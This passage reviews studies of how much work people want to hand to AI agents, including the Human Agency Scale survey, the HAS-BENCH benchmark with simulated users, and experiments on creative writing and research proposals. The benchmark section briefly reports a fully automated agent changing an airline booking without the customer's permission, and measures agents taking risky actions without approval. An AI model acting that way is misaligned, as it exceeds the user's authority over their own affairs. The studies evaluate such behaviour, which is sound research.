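Shao and colleagues took their tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and kept those that people do on a computer at least once a month, such as analysing a borrower's finances to judge the risk of a loan. Between January and May 2025 they recruited US workers through LinkedIn and the online platforms Prolific and Upwork. After they dropped occupations with fewer than ten respondents, they had 1,500 workers, 844 tasks and 104 occupations. Each worker talked about their job in a recorded interview and then rated only tasks they had done themselves. A group of 52 AI researchers and engineers rated what agents could do at the time, with at least two rating each task.

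The workers first rated, from 1 to 5, how much they would want an AI to do a task if the AI could do all of it. The average was above 3 for 46.1% of tasks. Tax preparers gave scheduling appointments a 5.00, while editors gave writing stories and articles a 1.60. In arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks averaged above 3. The most common reason workers gave for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work.

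The workers then chose a level on the Human Agency Scale. H3 was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. Editors were the only group who mostly chose H5.

Workers and experts agreed on the level for 26.9% of tasks. Workers chose more human involvement than the experts thought necessary for 47.5%, and less for the remaining 25.6%. Here are six of the ten occupations where the two groups differed most:

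| Occupation | Workers' most common level | Experts' most common level |
|---|---|---|
| Financial examiners | H4 | H1 |
| Travel agents | H2 | H1 |
| Medical transcriptionists | H2 | H1 |
| Lawyers | H3 | H2 |
| Public relations specialists | H3 | H4 |
| Aerospace engineers | H3 | H5 |

Many of the widest gaps are in routine paperwork, which experts thought an agent could do alone but workers still wanted some part in. The experts rated 16 occupations mostly at H1, including computer programmers and proofreaders. But aerospace engineers expected their work to need less human involvement than the experts did, so workers weren't simply protecting their jobs.

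The experts' ratings describe the agents of early 2025 and are now outdated, most obviously the H5 rating for mathematicians. The experts agreed only moderately on the H levels, scoring 0.51 on a measure where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

### What the survey can't show

Shao and colleagues call the workers' answers "desired" levels, but they asked how much collaboration "would be needed" to complete the task effectively. Someone who wants to hand over the payroll but expects an agent to get it wrong could answer H4. Part of the gap between workers and experts may therefore be a disagreement about how good agents are. The interviews support this reading. Of the 28% of workers who voiced worries about AI, 45% mentioned distrust of its accuracy or reliability, and only 23% mentioned losing their jobs.

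*Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) kept the "needed" wording and gave the scale to developers as well as workers. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asks people how much of a task they would want an AI to do, and separately how much collaboration they think the task would need. The first question comes closer to measuring a preferred level of automation.

The answers also depended far more on the person than on the task. Differences between tasks accounted for only about 5% of the variation in how much people wanted automation. With roughly eight ratings per task, chance must have strongly affected which tasks ranked near the top or bottom. When Shao and colleagues repeated the analysis on 238 tasks, the share rose to about 40%, but a rise was to be expected because they had chosen those tasks partly for agreement among raters.

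The survey's main limitation is that no participant worked with an agent at any of the levels. The popularity of H3 shows that many workers expect to share the work, but not that sharing it gives better results or takes less effort. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) similarly points out that research on preferences mostly examines what workers want, not what happens after their employer installs a system and decides who is responsible for its output. To find out which level works best, researchers would need to test the same task at several levels.

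### Turning a level into settings

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *HAS-BENCH* with 397 tasks, though with a simulated person. The tasks cover coding (115), customer support for telecoms (100) and shops (94), airline bookings (31), research proposals (30) and bargaining (27). "HAS" stands for human-agent systems, but levels A1 to A5 are the Human Agency Scale's levels with a different letter. The experiments used A1 (full automation), A3 (equal partnership) and A4 (agent-assisted, with the person leading).

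Wu and colleagues translated each level into a policy because a program can't follow a phrase such as "equal partnership". Each policy sets the agent's prompt, the channels between agent and person, the events that trigger an exchange, and the person's authority.

| | A1, full automation | A3, equal partnership | A4, agent-assisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Names nobody the agent can contact | Lists the users and explains how to ask them for help | The same, plus an instruction to give unrequested input high priority |
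| Channels | None | Clarification, feedback and control | The same three |
| Trigger | None | The agent asks and the user replies | The agent asks, and the user also sends one prepared message at a fixed turn |
| Authority | The agent acts alone | The user can approve or refuse medium- and high-risk actions | The same, but the user's say starts at a lower level of risk |

Clarification supplies missing information, feedback corrects a draft, and control lets the person approve, block or take over an action. The agent calls each channel as it would any other tool and pauses until it gets an answer.

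In one task, an airline customer wants to move a booking to the cheapest economy flights on the following day, but doesn't mention the cabin at first. The A1 agent keeps the original business-class cabin, changes the booking without permission and fails. The A3 agent asks about the cabin, shows the customer the flights it found, gets approval and passes. The A4 agent also passes, but the exchange takes 50% more turns.

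On the Human Agency Scale, a person at A4 contributes substantially throughout the task, but in the experiment's A4 policy they volunteer only a single scripted message with relevant information. Comparing A3 with A4 therefore mainly shows what happens when the agent receives some extra information without asking for it.

### Success, safety and the cost of involvement

Wu and colleagues ran five language models on every task at A1 and A3. A run succeeded if it met all the task's requirements, and the quality score gave partial credit for meeting some of them. The table shows the change from A1 to A3 in percentage points, averaged over the six areas, and the share of failures at A1 that became successes at A3.

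| Model | Success | Quality | Failures recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +16.9 | +20.5 | 28.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +13.7 | +19.2 | 22.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +8.9 | +10.3 | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +2.5 | +7.0 | 17.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.2 | +0.5 | 0.5% |

The smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, gained almost nothing. In its coding runs, the simulated person contributed 41% of the steps, but the success rate didn't change. Claude Sonnet 4 passed none of the research tasks at either level. At A3 it usually submitted a proposal, but the person had contributed only 11% of the steps, so the model had made little use of the available help.

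The recovery figures leave out tasks that a model solved alone but failed when a person was involved. In coding, GPT-4.1 recovered 24 of the 70 tasks it had failed alone, but failed nine of the 45 it had solved. On airline bookings, it recovered two tasks and failed four it had solved alone. Some of these changes may be noise, because each model had only one attempt per task at each level.

The safety results come from 35 tasks in which some actions require a person's permission. A run counted as safe if the agent took no such action without approval. Safety rose in all five models, by an average of 26.9 points. Much of this increase follows from the design, because an A1 agent cannot ask for approval and can stay safe only by not taking the action. The measure also counts any approval as valid, so a user who approved everything without reading it would get a perfect safety score.

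Wu and colleagues tested A4 only with GPT-4.1, and only on coding and research.

| | A1 | A3 | A4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, success | 39.1% | 52.2% | 63.5% |
| Coding, quality | 54.8 | 66.6 | 79.2 |
| Research, success | 13.3% | 66.7% | 70.0% |
| Research, quality | 40.7 | 77.3 | 82.7 |

The step from A3 to A4 looks like a real improvement in coding, where 19 tasks went from failure to success and six went from success to failure. In research, eight of the 30 tasks improved and seven got worse. A language model reviewed the 13 losses across both areas and attributed seven to a message that came too early and six to one that was redundant or distracting.

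The measure of the person's effort is the share of steps they take. From A3 to A4, this share rose from 22% to 27% in coding and from 7% to 14% in research. Elsewhere, Wu and colleagues give A3 shares of 32% for coding and 20% for research with the same model, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than its size. Steps are also a poor measure of effort, because approving a purchase and reviewing a long program could each be one step, and a simulated user spends no time on either.

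More involvement didn't reliably bring more benefit. GPT-4.1 gained most from A3 in research, where the person did the smallest share of the steps of any of the six areas. Wu and colleagues also sorted the tasks into six kinds by why they needed a person, and tested each channel on its own. Clarification worked best when the user had unstated requirements, rescuing 29% of failed tasks of that kind, against 21% with all three channels on. Feedback worked best when several people's wishes had to fit together, rescuing 35% against 24%. In five of the six kinds, the best single channel beat all three together, though some of the differences were small.

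### A person played by a language model

The main weakness of these results is that a language model plays the human in every run. In the main experiments, GPT-4.1 played the user and also judged any results that a program couldn't check. GPT-4.1 was also the agent with the largest gains, so in those runs it was agent, user and judge.

Wu and colleagues tested whether the simulator mattered by rerunning 60 tasks with different models simulating the user. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, success was 15.0% at A1. At A3 it was 26.7% with GPT-4.1 as the user, 30.0% with Claude Sonnet 4, 33.3% with GPT-4.1-mini and 40.0% with DeepSeek-V3. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, success rose from 8.3% at A1 to 11.7% at A3 when it also simulated the user, and to 21.7% when GPT-4.1 did. Success improved with every simulator, but for each agent the largest gain was more than twice the smallest. All the simulators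 are language models, which probably behave in some ways that people don't, such as reading every message.

The simulated user's personality also had a large effect on success. Wu and colleagues wrote three characters for each area; those for coding were a novice, a senior reviewer and an impatient "speed hacker". With the level fixed at A3, GPT-4.1's success varied by 22 points between the three coding characters, more than the 13 points it gained by moving from A1 to A3. In bargaining, it varied by 63 points. A benchmark result for a level therefore depends partly on which characters the designers chose to simulate.

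Four human reviewers judged whether 79 of the scenarios were realistic, complete and useful, with three reviewers assigned to each scenario. The scenarios scored 18.1 out of 20 on average, and 91.1% passed. This is good evidence that the tasks make sense, but the reviewers didn't compare the simulated users' behaviour with that of real users. Wu and colleagues also describe a plan for people to check 600 of the language model's judgements, but report no results from it.

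The choice of tasks also favours human involvement. Wu and colleagues excluded any scenario that an agent could complete just as well alone. That makes sense for a benchmark of collaboration, but it makes the average gain at A3 weak evidence about ordinary work, much of which an agent could do without asking anyone. The five models date from 2024 and 2025 and are far behind the best current ones. A stronger agent would fail less often for lack of skill, but it couldn't discover a preference that the customer hasn't mentioned through skill alone.

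### An earlier experiment with real people

An agent doesn't have to stay at one level for a whole job. Salikutluk and colleagues (2024) tested whether changing levels helps in *An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration in a Shared Workspace Setting*. The experiment is now of historical interest because its agent, a cartoon robot, followed hand-written rules and used no language model. Its users, however, were real people.

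Fifty people aged 18 to 34 played a computer game in which they and the robot sorted deliveries in an office. Only the person could pick up documents and only the robot could fetch their labels, so they had to cooperate. Each book or finished folder on the shelf earned five points, and each piece of rubbish in the bin earned one. Someone also had to answer the doorbell before a delivery left, and the person often couldn't see it.

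Ten people played with each version of the robot, for three rounds of eight minutes. The versions differed in what the robot did when it ran into a problem or noticed a more urgent job:

| Robot's autonomy | What it did | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stopped or carried on until the person gave a command | 206.0 |
| Low | Asked what to do | 197.4 |
| Moderate | Suggested an action and waited for approval | 203.3 |
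| High | Acted and told the person | 210.9 |
| Changing | Chose among these by rule, according to the situation | 220.0 |

For example, if the changing robot was confident about which colour of label the person needed, it brought the label without asking, and otherwise it asked. When the doorbell rang, it either answered the door without asking or suggested that the person go, for instance because the person was closer.

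Teams had the highest average score with the changing robot, and Salikutluk and colleagues conclude that they performed best with it. But none of the differences in score were statistically significant. The changing robot's nine-point lead over the high-autonomy robot is about a quarter of the typical spread between rounds, so it could easily be chance. Teams accepted significantly more deliveries with these two robots than with the other three. This suggests that the benefit came from letting the robot answer the door without asking, which both could do, and not from changing levels.

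People rated the changing robot as the most intelligent, at 3.6 out of 5 against 2.1 to 2.6 for the others, but only its difference from the robot with no autonomy was significant. They disliked robots suggesting that they change what they themselves were doing. Several found these suggestions disruptive, or pointless because they were already about to do what the robot suggested.

The players also ignored many of the robot's messages. The low-autonomy robot asked what to do 2,181 times and got an answer 27% of the time. Some players said they missed messages because they were busy with their own part of the job, and some found it awkward to switch from the keyboard to the mouse to reply. The simulated users of the 2026 benchmark have no other work to do, and the agent waits for their answer. An A3 agent that depends on answers to its questions may therefore do worse with a busy person than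 it did in the benchmark.

The results with LLM agents support only part of the case for changing levels. Wu and colleagues found that the most useful kind of involvement depended on the task, and that a badly timed message could spoil an otherwise successful run. Both findings fit the idea that an agent should adjust to the situation. But Wu and colleagues kept each run at one level, so they didn't test whether an agent does better when it changes level.

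## Creative writing when the person leads and when the model leads

Since creative writing has no single correct answer, researchers ask whether the text got better, whether it took less effort, and whether the writer still feels like its author. A tool that improves one of these may worsen another.

When many people use the same tool, their outputs can also become less diverse, such as when essays share themes, examples or phrasing. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) calls this homogenisation. It can happen even while each person's own text improves.

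Most of the writing tools that researchers have tested suggest or rewrite text, and the person decides what to do with it, so these tools are not agents. The closest to an agent is a chain of AI writers, described below, that plans, drafts and revises a story by itself.

### One idea, five kinds of help

Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, compared human-led and model-led help in an experiment with 486 people in the UK. Each person had to find a new use for car parts such as cameras, lights or speakers. The task is closer to product design than to fiction, and most of the published answers are only a few sentences long. Participants worked in one of five ways, and those that involved AI all used GPT-4.1.

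- **Model-led:** The participant typed an idea of at most ten words. The model rewrote it once to make it more original and useful, and the participant could edit the result.
- **Suggestions:** The model offered three alternatives to the participant's idea, and later three ways to develop it. The participant did the rewriting.
- **Questions:** The model used facts about car sensors and analogies from other fields to open up three alternatives. The participant picked one, and the model asked questions about it.
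- **Plain chatbot:** The participant could chat freely with the model and copy its answers.
- **No AI:** The participant worked alone.

Maier and colleagues call the suggestion and question versions human-led. On the condensed ten-level list, the suggestion version is at level 3 and the model-led version, which offers a single option, is at level 4. The question version has no clear place on the list, like the open questions of Feng's L3 agent.

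Four people from the innovation department of a car manufacturer rated every idea from 1 to 7 for originality and usefulness, and the average of these ratings was the quality score. Participants rated their sense of ownership from 1 to 7. The workload score used only mental demand and effort, two of the six NASA-TLX dimensions. To measure diversity, the researchers used a language model to turn each idea into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated how far each embedding was from the average of the others in its group.

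| | Quality | Diversity | Ownership | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-led | 3.11 | 0.309 | 5.03 | 40.9 |
| Questions | 2.96 | 0.379 | 5.71 | 60.0 |
| Suggestions | 2.78 | 0.333 | 5.24 | 58.3 |
| Plain chatbot | 2.70 | 0.378 | 4.99 | 50.0 |
| No AI | 2.68 | 0.343 | 6.11 | 57.4 |

Only the model-led and question versions produced significantly better ideas than working alone. The model-led version improved ideas by about half a standard deviation and the question version by about a third, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

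The versions differed far more in effort. The model-led version cut reported workload by 16 points compared with working alone, while the question version did not reduce it. Letting the model lead therefore suits someone who wants a decent idea with little work.

People who worked alone felt the most ownership. The question version scored well above the model-led version and the plain chatbot but 0.4 points below working alone, so Maier and colleagues overstate the result slightly when they say that it preserves ownership. More effort did not reliably come with a stronger feeling of ownership. The suggestion version was almost as demanding as the question version, yet its ownership score was not significantly higher than that of the model-led version. Across all participants, workload explained only 3% of the variation in ownership.

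The researchers also read 20 conversations from each AI version. In the model-led group, 90% of people accepted the rewrite without adding anything. Accepting it was often sensible, even though it looks like over-reliance, because the model-led ideas had the highest average rating. The experiment included no deliberately bad rewrites, so it can't show whether people would have noticed one.

In the question group, everyone whose conversation the researchers read added something of their own. One participant proposed using car cameras for video calls, then turned the idea into a security system after reading in the model's reply that the cameras also work in low light and infrared. Across the sample, people who developed their ideas more deeply had more diverse ideas, but their ideas were not better and they did not feel more ownership of them, which makes it harder to attribute the gain in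 quality to the extra thinking.

Wording may partly explain the result. The published examples from the question group are polished sentences much like the model's own, while two of the three from the suggestion group contain spelling mistakes. The raters were told to ignore style and grammar, but that is hard to do completely.

In a second experiment, 640 people came up with a product costing under £40 for university students, and 320 students rated the results. Two versions were model-led, one of which worked in several steps. The questions and both model-led versions improved quality over working alone, while the suggestions and the plain chatbot again did not. People felt more ownership with the questions than with either model-led version, but also reported more workload (57 against 44 and 46). The main trade-off therefore held for a different task and different judges.

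### Sentences and paragraphs

*Shaping Human-AI Collaboration* (Dhillon, Molaei and colleagues, 2024) varied how much text the model suggested at once. The study recruited 131 people through a US university's health system in 2023. Each wrote three argumentative essays of at least 250 words: one without help, one with next-sentence suggestions and one with next-paragraph suggestions. In the last two, the writer could press a key to see up to five suggestions, insert one and edit it. The suggestions came from GPT-3, which is very weak by current standards, so the experiment is mainly of historical interest.

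The table shows the changes compared with writing without help.

| | Sentence suggestions | Paragraph suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (1–7) | −0.29 | +0.18 |
| Ownership (1–20) | −3.66 | −5.65 |
| Satisfaction (1–20) | −2.14 | −1.89 |
| NASA-TLX (1–20) | −0.22, not significant | −0.66, not significant |
| Number of edits | −334 | −795 |
| Writing speed | No significant change | About a fifth faster |

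Sentence suggestions made the essays worse. Dhillon and colleagues put this more mildly in their abstract, writing that the suggestions did not significantly improve quality. They suspect that repeatedly switching between composing an argument and judging isolated sentences made writers lose track of their argument. Paragraph suggestions gave writers a larger structure to work with.

When the model suggested paragraphs, people wrote faster and made far fewer edits, but the work didn't feel significantly easier. They may have spent the saved effort choosing among five paragraphs and fitting one into their argument. People in the car-parts experiment had less to judge because the model produced a single finished idea, which most of them left unchanged.

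Both kinds of suggestion are at level 3 of the condensed list, but writers' ownership scores fell another two points when the suggestions grew from a sentence to a paragraph, the only change between them. Miller's separate dimension, how broad a task the person hands over at once, captures this difference better than the level does.

Paragraph suggestions improved quality mostly for people who don't write regularly, who gained 0.53 points, compared with 0.07 for regular writers. Professional writers showed no significant gain, but there were only about seven of them, so the experiment provides little evidence about experts.

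### When suggestions arrive unasked

In the essay experiment, the machine waited until the writer pressed a key. *Proactive AI as a Catalyst for Creativity?* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied suggestions that arrive without a request, using a Wizard-of-Oz design, in which a hidden person, the "wizard", plays the machine. Fifteen people outlined stories in two 45-minute sessions while a wizard watched their faces and screens and listened to them think aloud.

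One session used completions, suggested next sentences that the writer could add to the story with a click. The other used exploratory proposals, such as a question about where the plot might go, which the writer could like but not paste in. DeepSeek-V3 drafted suggestions every ten seconds while the text was changing. The human wizards mostly chose among these drafts and rarely edited them, so the writers were reading AI text that a person had filtered and timed.

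After a suggestion, people wrote about 1.2 times as fast as their average for the session. Yin and colleagues conclude that suggestions help writers recover when they are stuck, and eight of the fifteen writers said the AI helped them at such moments. But the wizards watched for frowns and long pauses to decide when to step in, and a writer who has paused is likely to speed up again anyway. Every session also included suggestions, so the experiment doesn't show how fast people would have written without them.

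The evidence on creativity is weaker still, because no one judged the outlines. The researchers instead measured how much each ten-second addition differed in vocabulary from the text before it:

creativity gain = Σ P(k) log [P(k) / Q(k)]

Here P(k) is how often word k occurs in the new text, Q(k) is how often it occurs in the earlier text, and the sum runs over all the words. A clever twist and a dull change of scene would both raise the score, because both bring in new words.

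The results on agency (the writer's sense of control) are more convincing. Writers reported more autonomy and ownership with proposals than with completions, but also more mental demand and time pressure. Across all sessions, the more they thought the AI had contributed, the less autonomy they felt.

Some sessions did not show this trade-off. To explain them, Yin and colleagues calculated "AI-augmented inspiration", the creativity gain divided by the AI's contribution. They measured that contribution as the similarity between each suggestion and what the writer wrote next. In sessions with a high ratio, writers were more likely to report both a large AI contribution and strong autonomy. One writer said that ownership lies mainly in the idea, and that the story's core direction hadn't changed even though the AI had completed some of the text.

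This account of how help can leave a writer in charge is plausible, but the ratio measures inspiration poorly. A writer who ignores every suggestion and writes something new also gets a high score, because the similarity is low. With only 30 sessions, the link is better treated as a hypothesis.

Suggestions also often referred to a sentence the writer had already moved past, and writers complained that frequent suggestions broke their concentration. Three of the fifteen writers wanted to combine the two modes. One of them would use proposals while the plot was still undecided and completions once it was settled, which would raise the level of automation partway through the job.

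### When everyone's ideas look alike

In the car-parts experiment, the model-led ideas were the best on average but also the most similar to one another. That similarity may not matter to a company that wants one good idea, but a company that asks a hundred employees for ideas loses some of the benefit of asking so many people.

The measured size of this effect can depend on text length and the choice of embedding model. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to different lengths and compared their embeddings. With two of the three embedding models, longer versions scored as more similar to each other. In one of these, average similarity rose from 0.452 at ten words to 0.612 at 150. Length had almost no effect with the third model.

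Length probably affected the car-parts data too, though Maier and colleagues used a different embedding model. Before anyone received help, the model-led group's ideas scored about 0.50 for diversity and the question group's about 0.37. Assignment to the groups was random, so the most likely reason is the ten-word limit on the model-led group's first ideas. Part of the drop in diversity after the model's rewrite may therefore come from the ideas getting longer. The comparison between finished ideas is safer because the published model-led examples are, if anything, shorter than the question group's, which should make them look more diverse.

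The plain chatbot scored as high for diversity as the questions did, but its ideas were no better than those of people working alone. Maier and colleagues suspect that some of these answers strayed from the task, so a high diversity score doesn't always mean better ideas. Support for the questions was also more mixed in the second experiment, where they led to more diverse ideas than only one of the two model-led versions, while the suggestions led to more diverse ideas than both.

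Letting the AI go first doesn't always narrow people's ideas. In *Productive vs. Reflective*, Xu, Konnova and colleagues (2025) gave 47 people design exercises in which they analysed a problem and proposed a solution. The AI filled in the whole template at once for one group, provided text one box at a time for a second, and gave a third no text. The first group wrote the most topically diverse final solutions but was less confident in its process than the other two. The sample is small, but a reasonable explanation for the different result is that these people read the AI's material and then wrote their own solution, whereas the model-led version in the car-parts experiment rewrote the person's idea.

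Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, tested where a person's contribution matters most when AI does nearly all the writing. Each story went through six stages: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. People did every stage for some stories, AI did every stage for others, and for the rest people took one role while AI did everything else. The experiment involved 333 people and 427 stories.

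Li and colleagues call the AI at each stage an agent. The all-AI chain runs from plan to finished story without a person, which puts it near the top of any automation scale. But the researchers fixed the order of the steps, whereas a full agent would decide for itself how to do the job.

Non-expert judges found the all-AI stories more creative than the all-human ones, but the AI stories were more alike. Adding a person to the AI chain had different effects depending on the role:

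- People who planned made the stories more diverse, and the stories stayed as creative as those from the all-AI chain. The planners still enjoyed the work.
- People who revised also made the stories more diverse, but less creative.
- People who wrote the draft or reviewed it added much less diversity.

Planning may have worked because AI tended to keep and elaborate on what was already in a story, while people more often cut or transformed it. An unusual plan could therefore survive all the AI stages that followed. Each arrangement produced only 21 to 24 complete chains, so the exact ranking of roles is less certain than the broad pattern.

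Human planning made stories more diverse than those from a chain with no people in it. The model-led car-parts ideas also began with a person, but they were less diverse than the ideas of people working alone. These results are compatible because a person's opening idea can make AI writing more varied but still leave it less varied than human writing.

### What science journalists would hand over

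Few professional writers took part in these experiments, and professionals have other reasons to care who writes the first draft. For *Helping Me Versus Doing It for Me*, Nishal, Lee and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 current or former freelance science journalists about pitches, the short proposals freelancers send editors to sell a story. The journalists looked at mock-ups of four tools: an open chatbot, one that helped with set subtasks, one that gave feedback on a draft, and one that wrote a whole pitch based on the journalist's past work.

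| Would mostly hand over | Would accept as a prompt for their own work | Would mostly keep |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for outlets, sources, data and earlier coverage | Possible headlines and email titles | The core idea of the story |
| Flagging problems of accuracy, clarity or bias | Ideas for getting past a block | The first draft and the opening |
| | | Their own voice |

Half of the journalists ranked the feedback tool first. Five chose the tool that writes a whole pitch, but they valued it for finding opportunities, not for its drafts. In terms of the four stages of automation, they would accept a high level for gathering information but would decide for themselves what to do with it. One journalist said that if something else writes the first draft, "I've lost some of the understanding."

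Another reason was that editors use a pitch to judge whether a freelancer understands the story and can write it, and an AI draft could misrepresent both. One journalist also expected that checking a generated pitch against the scientific study would be much harder than reading the study and writing the pitch. Several worried that the same tool would give many journalists the same ideas and style.

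Some journalists relaxed these boundaries and would accept an AI draft when they were exhausted, expected a rejection or had a routine story based on a press release. Some early-career freelancers were especially drawn to the speed. The boundaries also depended on what each journalist enjoyed. One liked working out which outlet would suit a story, a job that most of the others were glad to give up.

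PhD researchers may draw a similar line. *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work* (2026) describes a large group who seem to treat tracking and summarising the literature as support, unlike writing, designing experiments and analysing data.

However, people may use a working tool differently from how they say they would when shown a mock-up. The science journalists were happy to delegate searches, but *They Think AI Can Do More Than It Actually Can* (2026) reports that local journalists rarely use AI to collect data online, discover news or verify content, mainly because they distrust its accuracy and worry about data safety. They mostly use it to edit text and do simple research. They might delegate more of the data collection, news discovery and verification to a tool they could trust.

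## Research proposals written at three levels of human control

Much like a journalist's pitch, a research proposal presents an idea, argues that it is new and explains how the author would carry it out. The science journalists reacted only to mock-ups. In *Who Owns Creativity and Who Does the Work?*, Liu, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave researchers a working system and had them write proposals at one of three levels of human control (Low, Medium or Intensive).

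These labels describe the person's control, so they run the opposite way to most automation scales. Low control means high automation.

### Three agents and what the user could do

The system had three agents, each a language model with its own instructions and a search tool for academic papers. The Ideator took a few keywords, looked up related work and suggested several one-sentence research ideas (seed ideas). The Writer expanded the chosen idea into a proposal with a literature synthesis, research goals and a study plan. The Evaluator critiqued the draft's novelty, feasibility and impact and suggested improvements, which the other two agents then incorporated. The Ideator and Writer ran on GPT-4.1, while the Evaluator ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 because language models tend to judge their own text more favourably.

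Liu and colleagues fixed the order of these steps in advance, as in the chain of AI story writers. The levels differed in where the user could step in.

| What the user could do | Low | Medium | Intensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give keywords, then choose and edit a seed idea | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Search for papers and choose which to include | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tell the Writer how to change a section | No | Yes | Yes |
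| Highlight a passage for the Writer to revise | No | No | Yes |
| Edit the text directly | No | No | Yes |
| Change the Evaluator's criteria | No | Yes | Yes |
| Agree or disagree with its criticisms, or ask for more | No | No | Yes |
| Choose among its suggested improvements | Could only accept a proposed revision | Yes | Yes, and reword them |
| See each agent's steps and restore old versions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

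Medium and Intensive control differ much as the consultant and collaborator roles do on Feng's scale. A Medium user who dislikes a sentence has to describe the problem and wait for a new version of the section, while an Intensive user can retype the sentence. Under Low control, the agents write and revise the proposal without consulting anyone, which is about level 7 on the ten-level list. The user still picks the idea from a short list, which is level 3.

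A doctoral student in the Intensive group, who studies the security of open-source software, typed in three topics and got four seed ideas. The student chose and edited one about a dashboard that tracks hostile messages among developers and relates them to security flaws. A search returned 100 papers, and the student picked eight. The Writer drafted a literature section, and the student asked for more technical detail. The system then produced two research questions. The student asked for more and got three, each with two sub-questions. After the student endorsed three of the Evaluator's criticisms, the system rewrote every section and added six papers. The student reviewed the result and downloaded it about 17 minutes after starting.

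### The sessions and the scores

The study ran over Zoom from mid-June to early August 2025. The 54 participants were 40 PhD students, seven postdocs and seven professors or research scientists, in fields from chemistry to political science. All had published recently and already used language models in their research, so the results may not apply to newcomers or sceptics.

Liu and colleagues randomly assigned 18 people to each level. A session took about 90 minutes: 20 to learn the system, 35 to 40 to write proposals on the participant's own topic, five for the questionnaires and 20 to 30 for an interview. In a pilot, each person tried all three levels, but sessions took more than two hours, tired people out and led them to prefer whatever they wrote last.

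Before the analysis, the researchers used an algorithm to find and remove three people with extreme questionnaire scores, two very low and one very high, which left 17 people at each level. Removing people because of the ratings under study is risky in groups this small, where one extreme score can move the average by two or three points.

The table gives the average for each group. The p-value is the chance of seeing differences at least this large if the level of control had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The CSI (creativity support) and NASA-TLX (workload) scores both have a maximum of 100.

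| | Low | Medium | Intensive | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity support, weighted | 59.7 | 53.1 | 63.2 | 0.35 |
| Creativity support, unweighted | 66.8 | 63.6 | 71.5 | 0.16 |
| Workload | 50.4 | 52.6 | 51.6 | 0.88 |
| Distinct proposals per hour | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.22 |
| Full-proposal prompts per hour | 11.8 | 6.3 | 5.6 | 0.004 |
| Improvements selected per hour | 3.5 | 7.3 | 6.1 | 0.019 |
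| Section prompts per hour | Not available | 11.4 | 7.1 | 0.028 |

The only significant differences were in which functions people used. People using the Low version asked for a complete new proposal about twice as often as the others, but they had no other way to change a draft. This result confirms that the three versions worked differently but gives little evidence about which was better.

Users in the Intensive group saved their own edits only 2.5 times an hour, although one save could include many changes. They asked the Writer to revise a highlighted passage 5.7 times an hour and gave feedback on the Evaluator's criticisms 9.6 times an hour. They could edit the text themselves but often had the model do it, which narrows the practical difference between Intensive and Medium.

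### The dip at Medium

Creativity support was lowest in the Medium group. Liu and colleagues suggest that Medium gave people enough controls to burden them but not enough to make them feel in charge. People in the Low group could concentrate on producing many ideas quickly, and those in the Intensive group could fix what they disliked. The log fits this explanation, because the Medium group prompted individual sections far more often than the Intensive group. Someone who has to request a new section to change one phrase must then reread the whole section.

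But the dip may be due to chance. If control made no difference, the middle group would still score highest or lowest two times in three. The gap between Medium and Intensive is 10 points, but scores within each group vary so much that a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 24 points in favour of Intensive to 4 points in favour of Medium.

Liu and colleagues calculated that they needed 160 people to detect a medium-sized effect, which was impractical with sessions this long. They instead followed custom and chose 18 people per level, the median number of participants in studies at their field's main conference. The differences in their sample were slightly smaller than a medium-sized effect, so even 160 people might not have been enough to detect them.

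The dip therefore appears in this sample, but the study doesn't establish it as an effect of partial control. The results also don't rule out that support rises steadily with more control, or that the two are unrelated.

The nearly equal workload scores have a similar problem. Going from Intensive to Low reduced workload by 1.2 points on average, but the data are compatible with anything from a 10-point reduction to an 8-point increase. Participants also had about the same amount of time and could propose as many ideas as they liked, so someone who saved effort on one proposal could use it on another. A better test of saved effort would set a fixed task, such as writing one proposal of a given standard, and measure how long it takes.

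### Effort and creative support within each group

Liu and colleagues also looked at the correlation between workload and creativity support. A negative correlation means that people who reported more workload tended to feel less supported.

| Correlation of workload with creativity support | Low | Medium | Intensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted CSI | −0.56 | −0.57 | −0.21 |
| Unweighted CSI | −0.31 | −0.48 | −0.23 |

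The Low and Medium correlations are significant with the weighted score, and the Intensive one isn't. Liu and colleagues conclude that Intensive control gives a more favourable balance between effort and creative support. But a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another don't show that the groups differ. That takes a direct comparison of the two correlations, and Fisher's z provides one. It first converts each correlation r to a scale on which the margin of error depends only on the number of people:

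z(r) = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

This gives −0.646 for Medium and −0.209 for Intensive, a difference of 0.437. With 17 people in each group, the standard error of that difference is

√[1/(17 − 3) + 1/(17 − 3)] = 0.378

The difference between the two groups' correlations is about 1.2 standard errors, below the 1.96 needed for significance. If both groups had the same underlying correlation, a difference at least this large would occur about a quarter of the time. Each group would need about 44 people for the same two correlations to differ significantly.

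The result for Low is even shakier. Without the weights, the correlation shrinks from −0.56 to −0.31, which is close to the Intensive figure. The published p-value of 0.03 also implies a correlation of about −0.53 for 17 people, not −0.56, so one of the numbers is probably slightly wrong.

The correlations may not mainly reflect effort either. One of the six NASA-TLX dimensions measures how well people think they did, and a higher score means a worse performance. In the Medium group, this dimension had some of the strongest correlations with creativity support, at −0.83 for collaboration and −0.75 for enjoyment. People who felt the session had gone badly tended to rate the tool poorly, which could happen even if they hadn't worked any harder.

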